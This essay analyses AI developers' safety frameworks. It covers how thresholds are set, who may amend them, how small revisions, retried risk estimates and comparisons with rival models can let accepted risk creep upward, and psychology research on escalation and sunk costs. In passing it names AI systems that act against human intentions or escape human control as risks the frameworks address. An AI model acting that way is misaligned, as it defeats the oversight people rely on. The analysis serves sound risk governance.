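# How step-by-step revision can carry AI developers past their own risk thresholds

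## What do AI developers' safety frameworks promise?

A safety framework sets out how an AI developer will manage the risk that its most capable models contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The frameworks cover a few extreme dangers and leave everyday harms to other policies. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three main ones: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks, such as those on critical infrastructure; and AI systems that act against human intentions or take over AI research itself. These could severely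 injure many people or cause tens of billions of dollars in economic damage.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but replaced this promise with narrower, conditional ones in February 2026. OpenAI published the first version of its own framework in late 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Four more companies have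 joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with a published framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own that way, although laws in California and the European Union now attach some duties to them.

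### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to respond in a certain way if a model proves to have a certain dangerous ability. This approach suits dangers that do not exist yet, because a developer can decide on its response in advance without having to adopt heavy safeguards while its models are still too weak to require them.

Larch, an invented company, is worried about biological weapons. Its framework begins with a threshold, which a model reaches when it can significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree to make a known biological weapon.

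Larch then trains a new model and needs to estimate whether it has that ability. Testing this directly would mean having novices build a weapon, so Larch's staff use substitutes. They give the model exam questions from biologists, and they run a trial in which one group of novices plans harmless laboratory work with the model's help while another group has only a search engine. Suppose the first group gets 40 per cent of the steps right and the second 30 per cent. Larch must then decide whether a ten-point difference on a harmless task amounts to "significant help" with building a weapon. If it decides that it does not, Larch has made a rule-out, a finding that the model has not reached the threshold, and the commitment requires no further action.

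If the answer is yes, the framework calls for safeguards. Larch has promised filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and security strong enough to keep criminals from stealing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. Larch must also judge whether the filters it has built are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum treats this second judgement as a separate threshold. The first threshold marks an ability that could enable extreme harm, and the second marks whether the developer can safely release the model, or train it further, once the safeguards are on.

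The last part is what the developer will do if the safeguards aren't ready. Larch has promised not to release the model until they are. Some developers go further for more dangerous abilities. OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one, which also requires them during development. A framework without this part would still commit the developer to building safeguards, but it would set no consequence for finishing them late. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

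Estimates of whether a model has passed a threshold are often uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, describes several cases from 2025 in which developers could not rule out that further testing would show a new model to be past a threshold, and so applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. An if-then commitment therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases as well as clear ones, and its effect depends heavily on whether the developer treats an uncertain result as if the model had passed the threshold.

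### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Larch's threshold describes what a model can do. It includes no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe and no maximum probability that Larch would accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this kind of limit a capability threshold and distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which limits risk directly. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI developer could likewise promise that a model will not raise the probability of a given harm by more than a stated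 amount.

A numerical risk threshold is attractive because it directly concerns harm, which is what people care about. A capability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are, and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold also lets a developer hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, whereas separately written capability thresholds may unintentionally allow quite different levels of danger. And it settles in advance how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that whatever risk they have found is acceptable.

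The difficulty is in the measuring. Suppose Larch wanted to estimate how much its model adds to the yearly probability of a successful biological attack. Say that N people a year attempt one, that the model's help raises each person's chance of success by Δp, and that the filters stop a fraction f of them from getting that help. For small probabilities the added risk is then roughly

N × Δp × (1 − f).

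With N at 10, Δp at 0.1 per cent and f at 90 per cent, the answer is one in 1,000. But if N and Δp could each be ten times higher or lower, which is modest uncertainty for events that have hardly ever happened, the answer ranges from one in 100,000 to one in 10. An honest analyst could then report either a pass or a fail against any limit in that range. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the problem that Koessler and colleagues describe. There is little data from past incidents, and why AI systems fail is poorly understood. The necessary knowledge is also split between the company, which knows what its model can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack. A developer that must stay below a number also has a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty lets it do so with what the paper calls "an added veneer of plausibility".

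A capability threshold requires much less, because Larch only has to judge what help the model gives and can leave N out of the calculation. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer first state a risk threshold, then work out which abilities would push the risk above it, and write those abilities down as capability thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to define the underlying level of risk.

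Developers have mostly adopted the second half of this advice. Bengio and colleagues report that frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, and that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The Frontier Model Forum, giving the developers' side, says their risk estimates remain largely qualitative and that any numbers often come from consulting experts because historical data is lacking. xAI and Magic do use numbers, but these are scores on capability tests. Newer versions of the frameworks have only partly changed this. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on the leading companies published in July 2026 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, credited five developers with fuller frameworks but noted that these still "sometimes lack quantitative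 thresholds".

OpenAI's 2023 framework used the potentially misleading term "risk thresholds" for descriptions of capability. The distinction between risk and capability matters when a developer rewrites its thresholds. If Larch rewords "significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree" but has never stated the level of risk behind the original, an outsider can't check whether the new wording permits more danger than the old, because there is no fixed level of risk to compare it with.

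### Who sets the limit and who can move it

Larch wrote its own threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. Real developers divide these powers among officers and boards, and Anthropic describes its division in unusual detail in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

Anthropic writes the thresholds itself, and its own specialists estimate the risk from its models in a public Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and what it means for development and release. Promptly after approving it, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and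 elect part of its board. The board's and the Trust's own approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

The same two officers propose any amendment to the policy. The board approves it "in consultation with the LTBT", so the trustees are entitled to give their view but cannot veto an amendment. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. (Version 2.2, which METR quotes, required publication before a change took effect.) Some changes to the policy's meaning need no amendment, because the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

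Several groups can object, but mostly not to amendments. Employees may report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's reporting line. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and to update the board on such reports every quarter. But a breach is a departure from the current policy, so a properly approved amendment doesn't count as one. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, so they can dispute its estimates but not overturn them.

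Outsiders have a smaller role. The Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, who may publish their disagreements. Without such a request, Anthropic must commission a review only if it has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report also leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers' findings do not bind the company. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this check does not cover whether the resulting decisions were sound.

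Other developers have comparable arrangements, most of them less detailed. In the versions that METR compared, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes there. Magic requires its board's approval, with input from outside advisers, and states that it may raise its threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe. G42 commissions a yearly external review of its framework, but its executives approve the changes. All twelve frameworks provide for revision, but not all of them set conditions for halting.

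Developers have a serious reason for allowing themselves to amend their frameworks. Knowledge of what models can do, and of which abilities are dangerous, changes each year, and a threshold from 2023 may turn out to be badly drawn. But one argument for fixing limits in advance was that a company should not be deciding how much risk is acceptable while a valuable model is waiting for release. A developer that can amend its own framework may still end up making that decision then, and it is unclear how much its limits can restrain it.

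## How can small revisions add up to crossing a limit?

A developer can cross a limit it once set even if every model it releases passes the check in force at the time. The check has several parts, and changing any one of them can turn a fail into a pass.

Take Larch's trial again, in which one group of novices works with the model and another has only a search engine. Suppose Larch decided in advance that a gap of ten percentage points between the groups counts as "significant help". Trials can understate what a model can do, so Larch also adds a safety margin of two points to whatever gap it finds. A model then stays below the threshold only if

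E − B + M < T,

where E is the score of the group with the model, B the score of the comparison group, M the safety margin and T the threshold. Larch's new model gives E = 39 and B = 30. The left side comes to 11, which is more than 10, so the model has crossed the threshold and Larch owes the safeguards it promised.

### Six routes past the original limit

Larch could escape that result in six ways without changing the model:

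- Redefine the threshold: Larch decides that only a twelve-point gap amounts to significant help, and 11 is less than 12.
- Replace the test: Larch switches to a harder laboratory task, on which the groups score 24 and 18, and the left side falls to 8.
- Shrink the safety margin: Larch's staff have grown more confident in their trials and cut the margin to half a point, which gives 9.5.
- Lower the estimate: a reanalysis leaves out some participants who turn out to have had laboratory training, E drops to 37, and the left side falls to 9.
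- Soften the consequence: the model still crosses the threshold, but Larch now has to monitor its users and no longer has to delay the release.
- Change the baseline: the comparison group gets last year's AI models as well as a search engine and scores 36, which gives 5.

Any of these changes could be justified. The harder task may be closer to real weapons work, and a person planning an attack this year can use last year's models. But an outsider who wants to know whether Larch has kept its original promise would have to undo the changes and run the old check again.

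*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers' frameworks change, describes two revisions of this sort. The first is to a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It once covered a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", but the later version covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model with this ability therefore falls below the threshold until somebody uses it for that purpose. In the second revision, a developer replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models rated "high", on condition that the mitigations bring the risk down to that of a model rated moderate or lower. Unlike the old rule, the new one works only if the developer is right about its mitigations, though one could argue that it is no looser, since the public should face at most a moderate risk under either rule. The developer announced this second change in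 its changelog.

If a developer rewords a threshold or its consequences, the change appears in the published framework, where a careful reader can find it. Tests and estimates often appear only in separate technical reports, so a developer may be able to change them without amending the framework. Those changes may also need fewer approvals. At Anthropic, the board must approve new wording in the framework, but in most cases it doesn't have to approve a new estimate.

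### When each revision is compared only with the last

Suppose Larch revises its framework twice a year, and its rule is that no revision may raise the permitted risk by more than 10 per cent over the previous version. If L₀ is the risk that the first version permitted, then after n revisions that each use the full allowance the framework permits

Lₙ = L₀ × 1.1ⁿ.

Eight increases of 10 per cent multiply the accepted risk by 1.1⁸, or about 2.14. After four years, Larch accepts more than twice the risk it started with, although nobody there has ever approved a single increase of more than 10 per cent.

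The result depends on the steps mostly going the same way. Four increases of 10 per cent and four cuts of 10 per cent would leave the limit about 4 per cent below where it began. But the limit can loosen without anyone wanting it to. The people who review the eighth revision have in front of them the seventh version and a sensible reason for a small change. Some may have joined after Larch wrote the first version. And 10 per cent is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of catastrophic risk, so a reviewer who objected might well look pedantic.

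Expressing increases as percentages also makes it harder to see that the steps grow. Larch's first revision adds a tenth of the original risk, and its eighth adds almost a fifth. Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing increases in absolute terms for a related reason: a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each of Larch's revisions added only a tenth of the original risk, the limit would rise more slowly, but after eight revisions it would still reach 1.8 times its starting level.

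American regulators have long used this kind of comparison for medical devices. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way. *Left to Their Own Devices* follows one such chain. The FDA cleared a test for illicit drugs in 1995. That test was the predicate for diagnostic software for autoimmune disorders, cleared in 2005, which was in turn the predicate for a test cleared in 2008 that identifies where a tumour came from. All three use a computer program to compare samples with a database. Long chains are common for at least some products. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes and found a median of 33 earlier devices behind each, spread over about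 seven generations.

Researchers call this predicate creep. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, cite earlier work that counts it among the causes of some well-known failures, including metal-on-metal hip implants. They also write that the laboratory testing the procedure requires usually controls the risk from small changes. So a chain of comparisons becomes dangerous when comparison replaces testing the new device on its own.

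A fixed reference point stops small revisions from compounding. If Larch compares every revision with the first version and allows a total change of 10 per cent, a single 10 per cent revision uses up the allowance. Larch could still decide to double its limit, but somebody would have to argue for that before the board. Draft guidelines from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC (1997), combined a fixed reference point with a ceiling. They let power plants make changes that slightly increase risk, provided that the increases "and their cumulative effect" stay small. The regulator would not normally permit any further increase once the frequency of core damage exceeded one case in 10,000 reactor-years.

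### When only unwelcome estimates get a second look

A developer can exceed a risk limit without ever changing it, by repeating its estimate until the result falls below the limit. Suppose Larch has promised not to release a model with more than a 1.0 per cent chance of causing a certain harm. The true figure for its new model is 1.2 per cent, but Larch can only estimate it. Its estimates are normally distributed around the true figure, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Larch accepts any estimate below 1.0 per cent. If an estimate is higher, the staff look for what went wrong and try again, making up to four estimates in all.

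The chance that a single estimate falls below the limit is

Φ((1.0 − 1.2) / 0.3) = Φ(−0.67) ≈ 0.252,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one of four does so is

1 − 0.748⁴ ≈ 0.69.

The model should fail, and with a single estimate it would fail three times out of four. Under Larch's procedure, it passes more than two times out of three. A passing result won't look close, because the estimates that fall below 1.0 average about 0.82.

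Larch's staff can do all this in good faith. Every estimate of this kind has real flaws that people will find if they look. They look harder when the estimate would delay a release, so the flaws in a welcome estimate go uncorrected. The procedure also works very well on models that are safe. A model with a true risk of 0.8 per cent would wrongly fail a single estimate a quarter of the time, but it would pass within four tries more than 99 per cent of the time. Staff who had seen a few such false alarms corrected would have good reason to trust the practice.

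Independence is a strong assumption here, because repeated estimates tend to rely on the same experts, the same test questions and the same guesses about attackers. If every pair of the four estimates has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one pass drops from 69 to about 52 per cent. At a correlation of 0.8 it is about 41 per cent, and at 1 it is back to 25 per cent, because the repeats add nothing. Shared errors weaken the effect of repetition, but if the common assumptions are too optimistic, several low estimates will agree and appear to confirm one another. Completely changing the method between tries makes the estimates more independent and so raises the chance of a false pass again, even though it might seem the most conscientious response to a disputed result.

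Larch's procedure closely resembles what statisticians call optional stopping. A researcher tests the data as they come in and stops once the result is "significant", which conventionally means that chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. If the treatment being studied does nothing, a single test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how repeated testing changes that figure.

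| Number of looks at the data | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

These looks overlap, since each one includes all the earlier data. *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* gives the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests as 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40 per cent for ten tests. The overlap therefore cuts the false positive rate by about half here, much as correlation does for Larch, but leaves it well above 5 per cent.

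The effect can be stronger for a researcher who is already close to the threshold. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which there is no real effect and the first result just misses significance, with a p-value of 8 per cent. If the researcher adds up to four more batches of data, each a quarter the size of the first sample, and tests after each batch, the chance of reaching 5 per cent at some point is two in three.

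Few of the people who do this are cheating. Of the 40 cancer trials that Pocock surveyed, 33 had analysed their results while the trial was running, and most had no agreed rule for when to stop. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a book on statistical methods that remain valid whenever the researcher stops, notes that scientists may not realise the practice causes problems. A reader usually can't detect it without knowing how the researcher collected the data. Similarly, an outsider who sees only Larch's final estimate usually can't detect the problem without knowing how the estimate was reached.

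Pocock's remedy is to choose the number of looks at the data in advance and set a stricter standard for each. With five looks, each needs a significance level of about 1.6 per cent to keep the overall rate of false positives at 5 per cent. Pocock applies this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. The last of five analyses gave a p-value below 5 per cent but not below 1.6 per cent, so the apparent advantage of one combination was interesting but inconclusive.

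Larch's worst mistake is to throw away the estimates it doesn't like, so an even simpler option is to fix the number of estimates in advance and average them all. Compared with using one estimate, averaging four would lower the chance of a false pass, to about 9 per cent if they were independent and about 20 per cent if they had a correlation of 0.5.

Pharmaceutical laboratories face almost the same choice when a batch of medicine fails a test. Inspectors have found firms that repeat the test until the batch passes and then ignore the failures, which FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls "testing into compliance". The guidance tells firms to set a maximum number of retests in writing beforehand, not to change it in response to the results, and to report every result. A firm may discard the first failure only if it finds and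 documents an error that explains the failure.

Retesting can still justify releasing a batch that failed its first test. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug must contain between 90 and 110 per cent of the stated dose, and the first test gives 89.5. Seven retests all give results close to 99 and a full investigation finds no production fault, so the firm might reasonably release the batch. In another example, the first test gives 89 and the retests give 90 and 91. The average of 90 would pass, but the retests tend to confirm the original failure. An AI developer will rarely have evidence as clear as seven matching retests, but it can check its favourable estimates for errors as thoroughly as its unfavourable ones and keep both on record.

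### When the measure of risk is a rival's model

In the last example, risk grows even though no one revises a framework or repeats an estimate. Suppose that every developer may release a model up to 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already available. If each release uses the full allowance, then after twelve releases the riskiest model carries 1.05¹² ≈ 1.80 times the original risk. Four companies with three releases a year each would reach that level in a year, and each could truthfully report that it had never exceeded the 5 per cent allowance.

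The 5 per cent figure is invented, but comparison with rivals is common. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that, as of October 2025, at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred to such comparisons explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". One of several considerations in Google DeepMind's decision was that, if similarly capable models have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

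These clauses rest on a respectable argument that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strict filters on Larch's model cost money and may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive, but say the total risk stays the same only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Other dangers grow with every additional model. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second one like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one does. So if the risk from the worst single model rises by 80 per cent, the total risk could rise by much more.

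OpenAI's clause was stricter. The company could adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming what the rival had done and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it had to stay "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". If the models were equally capable and developers had perfect information about each other, this would stop risk from rising, because each developer would end up a little safer than the one it was copying. But companies keep some of their safeguards secret, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably measure even their own. If Larch overestimates a rival's risk by 6 per cent and then stays 1 per cent below its estimate, it ends up about 5 per cent above the rival, and the risk starts compounding again. The condition also concerns safeguards, so it would not by itself prevent a rise in risk from a more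 capable model with slightly better filters.

The level tends not to come back down. A developer cannot recall published weights, although it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging new open-weight releases by earlier ones. It also warns more generally that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". Koessler and colleagues point out that expectations can also raise the level. If developers count the risk they expect from rivals' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

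The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep", in which many small increases, none large enough to cross a threshold, compound into a large one. An absolute limit would stop it. If no model may carry more than 1.2 times today's risk, the fourth release in the example would exceed the limit, because 1.05⁴ is about 1.22. The limit has to fix the level of risk as well as the wording, because a framework can keep the phrase "no more than a small increase over existing models" for years while the risk it permits keeps rising.

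The Forum also gives arguments against a fixed standard: it could handicap a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead, a company may be unable to keep to it unless the whole industry does, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. These are strong objections to expecting one company to keep to a fixed standard alone, and an absolute limit on Larch's models would not cap the risk from other developers' models. But it would keep a rival's decision from changing how much risk Larch may add. A developer can also use both kinds of comparison. When the Forum surveyed its members in June 2025, Anthropic compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed baseline from 2023, and considered what rivals were doing only when deciding which safeguards to require.

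## Do decision-makers keep to limits they set in advance?

Small revisions add up to a large one only if people keep making them in the same direction. One psychological reason to expect this is escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a chosen course, or invest more in it, after evidence against it appears. The idea comes from an experiment that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976, and attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. A few other experiments are closer to an AI developer's situation because they test whether people stop at a limit they set in advance.

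### Staw's experiment

Staw asked about 240 business undergraduates to imagine being senior executives of a declining company. The company had to give all of its $10 million in extra research money to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. About half of the students chose the division themselves, and the rest read that another executive had already chosen. The students then saw the next five years' results. For some, the division that got the money had gone from losing $1.1 million a year to losing $4.2 million, while the other had become profitable. For others it was the reverse. The students then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

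Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report in *Escalation Bias* that students who had chosen a division themselves gave it more new money if it had done badly than if it had done well. They gave it 64.8 per cent of the new money, or about $13 million, after bad results and 46.0 per cent, or about $9.2 million, after good ones. The results made less difference to students who had inherited the choice.

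The usual explanation is self-justification. People like to think well of themselves, and a failed decision makes that harder. *Vicarious entrapment* describes them as investing more money in the hope of proving that the first investment was right. Other people may also be judging them. Armstrong and colleagues note that a manager whose career depends on avoiding visible mistakes might sensibly support a bad project until it succeeds, even though this is irrational for the firm.

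Armstrong and colleagues got the original case from Staw and changed the decision from research spending to advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves, so the effect should have been at its strongest. The table shows the share of the $20 million that participants put back into the division they had chosen.

| Experiment | After bad results | After good results |
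|---|---|---|
| Staw, research, yearly results | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| 1, advertising, yearly results | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| 2, advertising, yearly results | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 2, advertising, quarterly results | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| 3, advertising, yearly results | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| 3, advertising, quarterly results | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| 4, product design, yearly results | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| 4, product design, quarterly results | 47.5% | 56.3% |

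Only two of the seven new comparisons were in the same direction as Staw's result, and neither difference was statistically significant. On average, people reinvested 54.1 per cent after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good ones.

A more recent attempt to replicate Staw's result also failed to detect the effect. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about one and a half times the original sample. Participants gave somewhat more to the successful division, but whether they had chosen it themselves made no detectable difference. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It left out one step, in which the participants responsible for the first choice briefly wrote down their reasons. That step could matter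 a great deal if self-justification drives the effect, but Armstrong and colleagues kept it and still found no effect.

Other replication attempts have been more favourable. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support for Staw. Sleesman and colleagues reviewed the large older literature in a 2012 meta-analysis. One study from that literature, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), found that responsibility and bad results each contributed to escalation among 257 undergraduates, but that escalation could occur without them.

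Even where the responsibility effect appears, it may not be a mistake. Staw's students could not tell which division would earn more from the new money, so they could reasonably back either one. When Armstrong and colleagues read their participants' reasons, most seemed sensible. People wanted to spread their risk and avoid abrupt changes in policy. The effect is therefore too uncertain to support much of an argument about AI companies by itself.

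### Money already spent

Research on sunk costs, which are costs that nobody can recover, has a clearer standard of error. Say that a company has spent S on a project, that finishing it will cost a further c, and that the finished project will be worth V. Finishing leaves the company with V − S − c and stopping leaves it with −S, so it should finish only if

V − S − c > −S, that is, if V > c.

The money already spent appears on both sides and cancels out.

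Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that many people are more willing to spend money on a project if they have already invested in it. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 per cent complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish. Another 60 students read that the company had not started developing such a plane but could spend its last $1 million on one, with the rival's plane already on the market. Only 10 of those 60 students would have spent it.

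Arkes and Blumer then asked new groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Students who read that the project was nearly finished put the chance at 41 per cent on average, and those who read that it had not begun put it at 34 per cent. The difference is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but it shows up in how students judged the plane's prospects, not just in whether they chose to continue. The experiment could not show whether greater optimism led students to continue or followed from their decision to do so.

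The effect also appeared outside questionnaires. A university theatre gave discounts at random to some season-ticket buyers and charged others the full $15. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, against 3.3 for those with a discount. The difference was no longer significant in the second half. In another study, students imagined they had paid for two ski trips and had to choose one. About a third picked the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, and having studied economics didn't seem to change this.

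Arkes and Blumer think people continue because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted money. They also draw on prospect theory, which holds that when people make choices under risk, each further loss hurts less than the one before. On this theory, someone who has already lost a lot has reason to risk losing slightly more, because the extra loss would hurt little compared with the benefit of a recovery. Personal responsibility had less consistent effects. When the questionnaire described somebody else's airline, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85 to 64 per cent. In the ski-trip question, however, it made no significant difference whether people had paid for the trips or won a free one.

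Sunk-cost effects do not appear reliably either. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse effect in a task that measured their behaviour. Questionnaires may therefore exaggerate how often people keep investing because of what they have already spent.

### Do preset stopping rules work?

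A safety framework is partly a stopping rule that a company writes for itself before it knows what its next model can do. Experiments on whether such rules help have had mixed results.

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw compared six ways of reducing escalation. Setting a minimum target, with the understanding that the policy would change if results fell short, reduced people's commitment to a losing course. Making failure less threatening also helped, as did judging people by how they reached a decision rather than by how it turned out.

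*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports less encouraging results from controlled experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to withdraw a new product after a failed launch. The executives showed a strong bias towards keeping it. Of the five decision aids the researchers tried, two made little difference: giving executives better information, and having them commit at launch to a decision rule of their own.

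That result is the most relevant here because the participants were experienced managers who had written the rule themselves. To see how such a rule might fail, suppose an executive has promised to withdraw a product if it sells fewer than 10,000 units in a year, and it sells 8,500. The executive might reason that sales would surely have passed 10,000 without the warehouse strike in March, that the promise did not mention strikes, and that it would be foolish to abandon a good product over one. Larch's staff could reason in the same way about a trial in which some participants already had laboratory training.

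The experiment still differs from Larch's situation because an executive in a study can drop a rule without anyone outside noticing, whereas an AI developer publishes its framework and may be criticized for changing the text. Publication might strengthen a self-written rule, at least against changes to its wording.

There is also evidence that people sometimes keep to their limits too rigidly. The psychologist Chip Heath found in 1995 that people who had set a budget would stop once they had spent it, even if continuing would be profitable. For example, a company might have spent its $5 million budget and need another $1 million to finish something worth $4 million. It would lose $5 million by stopping but only $2 million by continuing. Having a budget leads people to count the money already spent, which they ought to ignore, so they make the sunk-cost mistake in reverse.

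Heath argued that people overspend mainly when they have set no budget or find their spending hard to track. This may explain some of the disagreement between the experiments. It is easy to tell when a sum of money has run out, but people can disagree about whether a product launch has failed, and even more about whether a model gives "significant help" with a biological weapon. If Heath is right, developers should find it hard to keep to the qualitative limits that fill most frameworks, and easier to keep to limits they can measure.

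Heath's finding also supports those who want room to amend a framework. A company that sticks to a badly drawn threshold may hold back a harmless model at great cost, much as the company in the example abandons a project it should finish. An experimenter knows the values of V and c, and so can say when stopping is a mistake. Nobody knows the corresponding values for a frontier model, so it is much harder to tell a sensible amendment from a rationalisation.

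### Would a new decision-maker do better?

If people escalate to justify their own earlier choices, somebody else should decide whether to continue. *Vicarious entrapment* cites three studies, including Staw's, in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. In a working organisation, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon found conditional support for giving the first decision and later ones to different people (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management of Escalation*). But Armstrong and colleagues report that the same study found no escalation bias, possibly because the decision was a familiar one for the staff, so it is a weak test of whether changing the decision-maker reduces escalation.

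Changing the decision-maker could help because someone who didn't start a course of action might judge the same evidence differently. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues (2012), participants obtained information about a course of action before deciding whether to reinvest in it. Those who had started it evaluated the information with a bias towards reinvesting, and this bias explained part of the effect of responsibility on escalation.

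A new decision-maker may still be influenced by the effort others have already put in. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two preregistered experiments in which people were more likely to persist with a task when a partner had put effort into it. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decisions, though the researchers had not predicted this. A new chief executive who has to tell the people who built a model that the company will not release it is in a somewhat similar position. Having a different person make the second decision probably works best if that person has no ties to whoever made the first.

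### How well does this fit AI developers?

Sunk cost is a poor explanation for the leading AI developers' behaviour, because the experiments involve failing investments and these companies are growing fast. A worrying result on a capability test is often good for a developer's business, since customers will pay more for a more capable model. Larch may have spent a fortune on training, but the revenue it expects is reason enough to want to release the model, whatever it has already spent. Prospect theory doesn't explain much here either, since it predicts extra risk-taking by people who are already losing. It might apply better to a developer that has fallen far behind its rivals and sees one risky release as its chance to recover.

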